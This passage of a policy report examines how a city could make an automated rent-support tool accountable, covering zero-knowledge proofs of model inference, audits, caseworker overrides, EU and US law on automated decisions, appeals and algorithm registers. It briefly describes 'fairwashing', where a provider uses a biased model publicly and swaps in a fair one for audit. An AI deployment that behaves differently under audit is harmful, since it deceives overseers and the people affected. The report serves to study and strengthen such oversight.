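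A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It lets tenants check that all their decisions used the same A, even though they never see the rule. Without the proof, the city could publish a meaningless string as its commitment, and nobody would find out until a court asked the city to open it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) apply the same combination of commitments and proofs to economic mechanisms such as auctions, where an organiser may want to keep the rules hidden but still has to convince bidders that it followed them.

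The city can also prove facts about a hidden rule, for example that the rule never uses a certain input. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender proving invariance for one applicant by showing that her credit score would have been the same if her gender were reversed.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 people a year permanent residence. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order, and takes a calculated number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from those who think they earned their visas by helping the United States. Programming errors also led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

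Reading the program could not have settled these suspicions. The program took its random numbers from the operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners. An official could also have run it repeatedly until a friend won.

To prevent this, the program can calculate all its random numbers from one starting value, the seed. Rerunning it with the same seed gives the same winners, so the department must not control the seed. Kroll and colleagues suggest making the seed by combining a number that the department fixes before anyone applies, a number from a public draw or from independent organisations, and a code calculated from each person's application. The department would commit to its program in advance and to the applications, then prove that the program, the applications and the seed produced the announced winners.

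The city could do the same if it held a lottery for its last 400 places. It would commit to a number, say 417, before a tenants' association drew another, say 902, at a public meeting. The seed would be the last three digits of the sum, 319. The seed is random as long as either party chose at random and neither knew the other's number. If the city could choose its number after hearing 902, it could produce any seed it liked. A real seed would have far more digits, because with only 1,000 possibilities someone could work out every result in advance.

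The department could still invent applicants and give their winning places to whomever it chose. Proving that every entry belongs to a real person is difficult, and Kroll and colleagues refer to research on secure voting for ways to do it.

### How to prove a model's output

A neural network mostly adds up products, so a proof about a model is largely a proof about long sums. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum without doing all the additions. For example, if f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy, and x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values are 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the prover claims that they add up to 15.

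The prover sums f over y alone and sends the result, g(x) = 5 + 5x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15, picks a random number, say x = 7, and calculates g(7) = 40. The prover then sends f(7, y) = 15 + 10y. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 40, picks y = 4, gets 55, and confirms directly that f(7, 4) = 55.

A prover who claimed 16 would have to send a line other than 5 + 5x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have to defend another false number in the next round, and the last check would fail. Real verifiers choose from so many numbers that picking that point is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

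In a proof about a model, the prover commits to the weights and so can't make up convenient ones. For steps that aren't sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. A zero-knowledge version also masks the prover's messages with random numbers.

The verifier has little to compute, but the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers.

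### What proofs cost

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares several systems. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In 2025, zkGPT took about 22 seconds without a graphics chip, but for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still described such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

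By November 2026, Solberg's own system could prove a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, about 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof costs 6.4 cents. If each rent-support application took 4,096 tokens, proving all 10,000 would take the card eleven days and cost $640. The proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and checking each one takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core.

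Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, a number the city would reach in its second year. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but the proofs also reveal information about the tenants' files, so they are suitable for an auditor but not for publication.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proved a 400-billion-parameter model on 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, about nine seconds per prompt, after a one-off commitment that took 39 minutes. By default, each proof covers only the next token. That would be enough for a tool that answers "approve" or "refuse", but 1,024 tokens leave room for only about 750 words of policy and evidence. Xia and colleagues also list a company's system that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, handling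 one request at a time, but they warn that the figures reported for different systems are not directly comparable.

Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Switching to a provable model would therefore change some outputs, and the city should test it like any other update. Song's system is meant to work with models as suppliers already run them, but it took 450 seconds of computing for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

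A predictive model with a dozen inputs is a much easier case because it needs a few dozen calculations per tenant, whereas a large language model needs billions per token.

### Following a bad rule

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. For example, the Australian government could have committed to Robodebt's averaging formula in 2015 and issued a valid proof that it used the formula to calculate each debt, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

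A proof also doesn't check how its inputs were recorded. If the northern and southern offices record income differently, the city can still prove that the tool handled both sets of numbers correctly. The proof covers the tool's recommendation, so it won't reveal a caseworker who overrides the tool only for applicants she dislikes.

A tenant who knows only that the city applied the same hidden rule to everyone can't argue that the rule is wrong or find out what would make her eligible. The case for hiding a rule is strong for tax audits but weak for rent support, so the city should publish its criteria and use secret commitments only for tenants' data and perhaps its fraud checks.

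### Proofs and audits

In an ordinary audit, someone independent inspects the system and a sample of its decisions. It differs from a zero-knowledge proof in several ways:

| | Ordinary audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The auditor sees the rule, the records and usually people's files | Outsiders see none of these, and anyone can check the proof |
| Cost | Mainly staff time; an auditor can examine an existing system | Computing for each decision, plus specialists to design the system for it |
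| Trust | The public relies on the auditor's skill and independence | The public relies on the cryptography and on software that few people can check |
| Coverage | Usually a sample, after the event | Every decision |
| Quality of the rule | The auditor can criticise it | The proof covers only properties that someone has stated exactly |

An auditor who can only submit cases and look at the answers learns much less than one who can also read the code, but either may be examining a different system from the one in use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for the public and swaps in an unbiased one for the audit.

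They propose a check that takes the server milliseconds, instead of the minutes needed for a full proof. The server commits to every intermediate value it calculated. The verifier picks one output at random and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it. She then picks one of those values, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. In their experiments, a model that behaved very differently from the right one never passed, but the check offers less protection against a model that differs only slightly.

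*TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. In its developers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, but checking the fingerprint requires a copy of the model. Trusted hardware, a chip that certifies which program it ran, is also fast, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Proofs and audits work well together. Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to open the State Department's commitment and check that the program follows the law. The proofs then extend that finding to every decision made under the same commitment.

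For rent support, the city could start with only commitments, which cost almost nothing. It would publish a commitment to the rule before each round and a commitment to the day's decision records every evening. An auditor could then rerun a random sample of decisions, knowing that nobody had altered the records since. If 1% of decisions departed from the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if an official had singled out one tenant among the 10,000, the same sample would include her case only 3% of the time. Requiring the city to prove that every decision followed the rule would expose it.

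## Setting rules for human review, correction and appeal

Even if the city can prove that its tool applied one rule to all 10,000 files, a caseworker still makes each decision and may override the tool's recommendation. An override can help a tenant whose payslip the tool misread, but it can also bring back the inconsistency that the city worked to remove, for example if one caseworker excuses a late form and another doesn't. Researchers studying reviewers at work have found both effects.

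### An experiment in college admissions

If reviewers simply follow the score they are given, the developer's choice among equally accurate models affects the decision even though a human makes it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Applicants no longer had to submit test scores, so the university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant's predicted chance of admission. Officers could use this score to decide which files to read early, but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

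The researchers built two models of the same type with the same inputs, but trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, yet they put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles. For each applicant, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. Neither model was clearly better, so the experiment avoided deliberately giving some applicants a worse score, which would have been unethical.

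The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4% of them when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the choice of model swayed admissions. The result is a bit less reassuring than it sounds, because the data only rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, and one point would be a quarter of a 4% chance of admission.

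The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have taken it seriously but known not to read much into a difference of a step or two. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters to a deployer because a tool that nobody heeds does no harm but isn't worth buying. Officers did admit more of the applicants with high scores, but the models predicted the officers' own past decisions, so this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores.

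### When overrides help and when they do harm

In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override the recommendation. According to Lee and colleagues, the economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges disproportionately used overrides to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

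Lee and colleagues also describe two studies of child-welfare workers who screen reports of possible abuse or neglect. In one, workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. In the other, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The workers' judgment reduced the gap to 9%.

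These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The admissions experiment tested whether arbitrary differences in scores affected decisions, whereas the Kentucky and child-welfare studies measured whom the overrides helped or harmed. If the city's caseworkers ignored the tool and refused every tenant they disliked, they would do perfectly on the first test, because the scores would not affect their decisions.

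What the reviewers know may explain part of the difference between Kentucky and the child-welfare offices. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. If the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate, the misconduct rate among released defendants would have been 2.4 percentage points lower on average.

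About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The 10% who did better had similar years of experience, but in a survey they put more weight on facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others put more weight on demographic factors, including race. After one of them heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, that judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. Reviewers therefore seem most useful when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. The admissions officers had such information, because they read recommendation letters that neither model had received.

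Software can also influence decisions more when it recommends one than when it only gives a score. Albright (2025) separated the two effects in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* using the Kentucky reform. Judges had already seen each defendant's risk category before 2011, so for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, the reform added only a recommendation of leniency. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 30–40%.

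Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, people find out, but nobody learns that a detained defendant would have been harmless. Caseworkers in the rent-support scheme would face similar incentives. An auditor may find a payment the city should not have made, while a wrongly refused tenant disappears from the records. Without rules to counter this, the city should expect overrides to lean towards refusal.

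Finally, reviewers differ in how closely they follow recommendations. The American Constitution Society's (2018) analysis of risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied greatly in this respect. Statewide averages can hide these differences.

The city can run its own version of the admissions experiment. When two equally accurate models disagree on a file, it would randomly choose which recommendation the caseworker sees. If caseworkers approve 60% of tenants when the tool recommends approval and 40% when it recommends refusal, the choice of model changes a tenant's chance of approval by 20 percentage points. With 500 files in each group, random variation alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six percentage points.

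### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes on its own. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

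A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a caseworker is involved. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

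The Dutch data protection authority has tried to specify what a reviewer must do. Its draft guidance of March 2025 called for reviewers who have real authority to overrule the software and who use that authority when the case warrants it. The final version followed in July and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A caseworker who sees only the tool's score and the figures behind it would not meet this standard.

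### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. If it detected possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers immediately stopped earning through Uber.

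The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. In *Automated decisions*, the French regulator CNIL (2026) explains that the first finding was based on the complete absence of human intervention in the process. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber rejects much of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European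 Data Protection Board summarised the case in October 2026.

The courts will have to settle the disputed facts, but the dispute is also about timing. A driver who can dispute a suspension gets a human review only after her income has stopped. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Under the authority's finding, Uber would have broken the rule even if its software had treated drivers consistently, applying the same thresholds to all of them.

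In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The United Kingdom has already moved in that direction, permitting most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards.

### Rights to correct, opt out and appeal

California and Colorado each have new rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them. California's rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, and they define involvement with a three-part test. The human reviewer must:

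- know how to interpret and use the software's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business whose reviewers pass this test does not have to give people any of the rights in these rules, including the right to appeal. This is reasonable if the review is real, but it gives businesses a reason to describe cursory reviews as thorough. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a human decision-maker, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The rent-support tool would meet that definition.

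| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or personal data | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Public benefits | Not among the decisions covered | Covered |
| Correcting data | A general right in the state's privacy law, which the new rules do not mention | A right to correct factual errors in personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
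| Opting out | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies | No |
| Human review | An appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, which a business can offer instead of the opt-out | On request after an unfavourable decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a meaningful review requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output. The act's phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken this right considerably. The act requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January that clarify these rights, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

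Excluding scores from correction matters because a score can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. Suppose the tool has a tenant's correct income, rent and savings but scores her too low because it handles irregular earnings badly. She has no wrong fact to correct, so her only remedy is a review by someone willing to disagree with the score.

An opt-out helps people who distrust software, but it also creates a second procedure. If caseworkers working alone approve more borderline tenants than the tool does, tenants who know this will opt out, and similar tenants who don't will be refused more often. The city can check for this with the random sample of files that its caseworkers already decide without seeing a recommendation. If the approval rate in that sample differs much from the tool's rate for the same files, the city should find out why before it offers the opt-out.

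### Who may override, and on what grounds

The city could let any caseworker override a refusal, but require a second caseworker to agree before anyone overrides a recommended approval. This counters the tendency to make the mistakes that nobody notices. The requirement would not necessarily discourage justified overrides, since the child-welfare workers departed from wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But it favours spending, so a city with a very tight budget might require a second caseworker to agree before overriding a refusal too.

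Appeals should go to a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. The city can also have her read the tenant's documents and write down a provisional answer before she sees the recommendation or her colleague's reasons. This takes longer, but it makes her less likely to agree without forming her own view.

The results from the bail courts suggest limiting overrides to cases in which the caseworker has information that the tool lacked or misread. The city could allow four grounds:

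1. A recorded fact is wrong.
2. The tool misread a document.
3. The tenant has given relevant information that the tool never received.
4. The file meets one of the triggers for the hardship standard.

A caseworker who thinks the tool gives savings too much weight should not correct for this in a single file. She may well be right, but then the criteria need changing for everybody, so she should report the problem to the people who maintain them. The list will still miss some unforeseen circumstances, so the city can add a fifth ground, "other", which requires a written reason and a second signature, and review these cases every month.

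### Recording and checking overrides

The city should record the caseworker's decision and reasons, which documents she opened, and who else approved an override. The list of documents is useful even when she follows the tool, because without it the record would look the same whether or not she reviewed the case carefully.

The override rate alone is weak evidence of how well caseworkers review recommendations. If they override 2% of them, the tool may be right 98% of the time, or nobody may be checking. To find out, the city can put 20 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' queue each month, and correct any errors they miss before the letters go out. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who monitored an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If the city's caseworkers behave the same way, they may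 miss the worst errors even when they catch small ones.

To measure whether reviewers agree, the city can have two caseworkers independently decide the same 200 files without seeing the recommendation, since two people who both follow the tool will agree whatever they think. Suppose both approve 110 files, both refuse 50, and they split on 40, with each approving 20 that the other refuses. They agree on 80% of the files. But each approves 65% overall, so they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, even if they decided at random. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

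κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.56, the two caseworkers' agreement is a bit more than half of the way from chance to perfect. The 40 files they disagreed on are more useful than the kappa, because a supervisor can read them to find out which words in the policy they interpret differently.

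The city should also compare caseworkers' override rates. If it assigns files at random to twelve caseworkers, each gets about 833 a year. With a typical override rate of 8%, chance alone would put most of them between 6% and 10%, so a caseworker who overrides 15% is almost certainly applying a different standard. Her standard may be the better one, since the best bail judges were also a small minority, so the city has to read her files to check whether her reasons are sound. It should also compare override rates between groups of tenants, separating overrides towards approval from those towards refusal, because a single combined rate would have hidden the pattern in Kentucky.

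### When only some people appeal

Suppose the tool checks tenants' declared incomes against tax records and wrongly matches 1,000 tenants to people with similar names and higher incomes. It recommends refusing all 1,000, and the caseworkers agree. One hundred appeal, and the city sees the mistake and approves them. The other 900 remain refused because of the same error.

The city may have respected every individual right to correction and appeal, but its treatment of like cases now depends on who complained. People who complain are rarely a random sample. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 tenants had help from an adviser:

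| | Wrongly refused | Appealed and won | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants with an adviser | 300 | 75 | 225 |
| Tenants without one | 700 | 25 | 675 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Tenants with an adviser were seven times as likely to get their support back as those without one (25% against 3.6%). Many of those without an adviser may not have known they could object. PPC Land mentions a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. If the city estimated its errors by counting appeals, it would also find them in only 1% of its 10,000 decisions, when the true figure was 10%.

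To avoid this, whoever decides an appeal should record whether the mistake could have affected other tenants. A mistyped rent figure probably concerns one household, while a faulty match almost certainly doesn't. If the mistake could be shared, the city can:

1. search its stored records for every case with the same fault;
2. correct the data and rerun those cases through the version of the tool that originally assessed them;
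3. have caseworkers check a sample of the new results, in case the correction has its own faults;
4. approve everyone who now qualifies, without waiting for them to appeal, and pay the support they missed.

Some of the 900 will not qualify even with the right income. If the rerun approves 780 and refuses 120, the city should write to the 120 as well, because their original letters gave a false reason and they may want to contest the true one.

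The city may have already spent the money for the 780 late approvals on other people. It could keep a reserve for corrections or fund these tenants first from next year's budget. Making them compete with new applicants would be unfair, since they qualified for money that the city gave to somebody else.

When a tenant wins an appeal because of her own circumstances, the city doesn't usually need to search for similar cases. If it excuses a missed deadline because she was in hospital, its records may not show which other tenants were in hospital. But if several tenants win on the same ground, the city should ask earlier applicants whether that ground also applied to them.

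### Repairing a system and repairing a caseworker

One of the better arguments for using software in such decisions is that the city can correct a mistake for everyone at once. If a caseworker has misunderstood how to treat disability payments, her manager can explain the rule to her, but someone then has to reread her 833 files. Her eleven colleagues may each have misunderstood something else, and they may return to old habits. With software, the city can correct the error once for all future cases and use the stored inputs to find the past cases it affected.

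In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that government agencies can often reuse an evaluation of a whole system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Caputo also proposes requiring agencies to go through a new legal process when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. This would slow down some repairs but stop agencies from presenting a change of policy as a technical fix.

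Software also spreads mistakes to everyone at once. One caseworker's misunderstanding affects a twelfth of the tenants, and those who appeal to somebody else have a good chance of escaping it. The same misunderstanding in the tool affects every tenant to whom it applies. A shared fault is at least easier to detect, because any random sample of files will contain examples of it. But Colorado was slow to fix its cancer rule even after newspapers had reported on it. Being able to correct every decision at once helps little if the organisation doesn't want to admit the mistake or pay for it.

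The argument is also weaker for a trained model than for a written rule. A programmer can change one line of a rule and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model to fix one kind of error usually changes some of its other decisions too. The city may do better to correct the data or add a written rule for the affected cases than to retrain the whole model.

Rerunning the tool also cannot correct decisions where caseworkers overrode its recommendation. If they had done so in 60 of the 1,000 mismatched cases, a rerun would show what the tool should have recommended, but not what the caseworkers would have decided if they had known the correct income, so someone would have to reopen and read those 60 files.

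## Publishing how a system decides

The 900 tenants shut out by the faulty income match had little chance of spotting the error, because the city had never said that its tool looked people up in the tax records by name. With system-level disclosure, such as a public note on how the tool checks incomes, an adviser would have known this and might have guessed the cause after seeing two or three odd refusals.

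### Who uses the information

Tenants want to know whether they are likely to qualify, which documents matter and whom to call. Few will search a government register. Tenants' associations, legal-aid offices and journalists see many cases and can compare them with the published procedure, so they need error rates for each group and a dated list of changes. An auditor needs the tool itself and the stored records, and the public entry should mainly give her claims precise enough to disprove. A court needs to know what the decision-maker relied on and whether the person affected had any real way to challenge the decision.

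No single document serves all these readers. People often demand the program's source code, but publishing it would help the auditor somewhat and would not help most tenants. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) consider open code generally neither necessary nor sufficient. They ask for a description of the system's logic that the people it affects can understand, and for independent tests of its accuracy.

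### An entry for the rent-support scheme

According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), the Dutch standard for register entries has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Headings like these can be filled in vaguely. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found entries in Canada's federal register that gave a system's data source only as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", a file-sharing program.

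The city could publish something like the following, if it uses a language model to apply its written rule. The figures are invented.

| Part | What the city writes | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The scheme supports tenants who spend more than 40% of their income on rent. The tool recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker. | Tenants |
| Inputs | Rent, from the lease. Income, from payslips and from tax records, which the tool searches by name. The tool does not receive nationality. Fraud investigators cannot see the file. | Tenants, advocates |
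| Rule or model | A language model (supplier and dated version) reads the documents and applies the published rule. A link leads to the city's full instructions. | Advocates, auditors |
| Role of humans | A caseworker decides every application. Last year caseworkers overrode 8% of recommendations, 5% towards approval and 3% towards refusal. | Advocates, courts |
| Error rates | In a check of 400 files, the tool recommended refusing 14 of the 220 tenants who qualified and approving 9 of the 180 who did not. | Advocates, auditors |
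| Changes | On 1 June the city installed a new version, which gave different answers on 45 of 500 stored files. | Advocates, auditors |
| Contact | The responsible team, its phone number, and how to correct a fact or appeal. | Tenants |

The city should publish error counts as well as percentages, so that readers can calculate the percentage they need. The tool wrongly recommended refusing 14 of 220 qualifying tenants, or about 6%. A tenant with a refusal letter would rather know how often refusals are wrong. The tool recommended refusing 185 people, the 14 plus 171 who did not qualify, so about 8% of those recommendations were wrong.

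An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. Suppose 50 of the 220 tenants have irregular earnings, and six of the 14 mistakes concern them. Their rate of wrongful refusal is 12%, against less than 5% for everyone else. With only 50 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so the city should say how many files it checked. It should also say who decided which tenants "qualified", since any mistakes those people made will carry over into the figures.

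If the tool gives labels instead of recommendations, the entry should state the probability each label represents. Moore and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the underlying probability.

### Registers and impact assessments in three countries

A register lists the systems that public bodies use, while an impact assessment examines one system's likely harms, normally before launch. The table compares how three national governments use both. The British rules come from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), and the Canadian figures come from Das and colleagues. The British and Dutch figures come from *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), which compared 8,368 records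 covering 72 countries.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Central departments and some other national bodies, for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Nobody by law, though ministries have promised to register their high-risk AI | Agencies that automate decisions about people must complete an impact assessment; a separate register covers AI in general |
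| What they publish | Purpose, data, how the tool works, impact assessments | The four sections described above | Description, users, status, data sources, supplier, results |
| Latest count | 133 records in mid-2026 | 1,507 records in mid-2026 | 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 bodies, in November 2025 |
| How full the entries are | Almost every field | About 84% of fields | 24% of entries do not specify their data |

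The British forms are detailed, but they may not be accurate or current. Nobody outside the publishing body verifies an entry, and a body that publishes nothing faces no penalty. Pi and colleagues describe a tool that two police forces registered in 2022 for grading the risk of domestic abuse. In the record, the forces promised an impact assessment before launch. By 2025 they had put the tool on hold, but the record contained neither the assessment nor any mention of the hold. Local councils don't have to publish, so in Britain the rent-support scheme could stay off the register.

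The Dutch algorithm register has grown quickly from a low base. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the national audit office found in October 2024 that only 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted in central government were in the register, although not all of them had to be. In September 2025, the responsible minister told parliament that the register had reached 1,000 algorithms and that a legal duty to register algorithms was not yet appropriate (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

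Gaps remain in what public bodies publish. In October, the Gemeente.nu headline *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) called algorithms that municipalities buy from suppliers a blind spot. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that in December the Dutch benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer these parents help, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But the audit office had warned that staff who look for fraud could read the notes from conversations with these parents. The parents would not have learned this from a statement of purpose alone, which is why the city's entry says who can see the file.

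Das and Guha also compared national registers with a Europe-wide catalogue. They could confirm only six matches between the 133 British records and the catalogue's 135 for the UK. Differences in names and definitions explain some of this, but registers clearly don't list every system. Of all the templates they compared, only the American one had a field for how to appeal, which is the information a refused applicant needs most urgently, and agencies often left it empty.

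### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas. The department has published an impact assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

An applicant could learn from the documents that the system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer. Only officers can refuse an applicant. They also screen the applicants the system has found eligible, without seeing its rules or analysis. The model is a decision tree, which the department preferred to more complex methods because it is easier to explain.

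The applicant could learn little about which facts the tree uses, how it separates the tiers, or how its sorting affects her wait. The assessment mentions tests for bias but repeatedly notes that the supporting material isn't public. Most of its questions are closed, and only nine of the 65 about risk require a long answer. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It contains little about nationality, which applicants suspected was important.

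The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, and about 5% of them concerned these visas. In these posts, applicants tried to infer the criteria from one another's results. One person asked whether C$1,500 was too little for a layover of about four hours, because a friend had declared that amount and the refusal cited insufficient assets. Others asked whether holding a US visa would speed up an application, or compared their waits with an official estimate that had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

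People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and the study doesn't establish that they had read the assessment. More importantly, many of their questions were about refusals, which officers decide, so publishing the entire decision tree would not have answered them. The department had described its software much better than the procedure around it. The city would repeat this mistake if it documented its tool in detail but didn't explain what caseworkers accept as serious hardship.

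### Two American cases on secret scores

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a score that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores and kept its formula and code secret. The district treated low scores as grounds for dismissal but did not check them, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's score could also require recalculating everyone else's.

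The teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a public employer to follow fair procedures before taking away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. The judge reasoned that a teacher who could not verify her score had no meaningful way to show it was wrong. The parties settled that October, so no court gave a final ruling on the claim. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

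A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted the use of scores calculated by a secret method in a criminal case. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not challenge the scores because the tool's maker would not reveal how it weighted the facts. The court upheld his six-year sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals.

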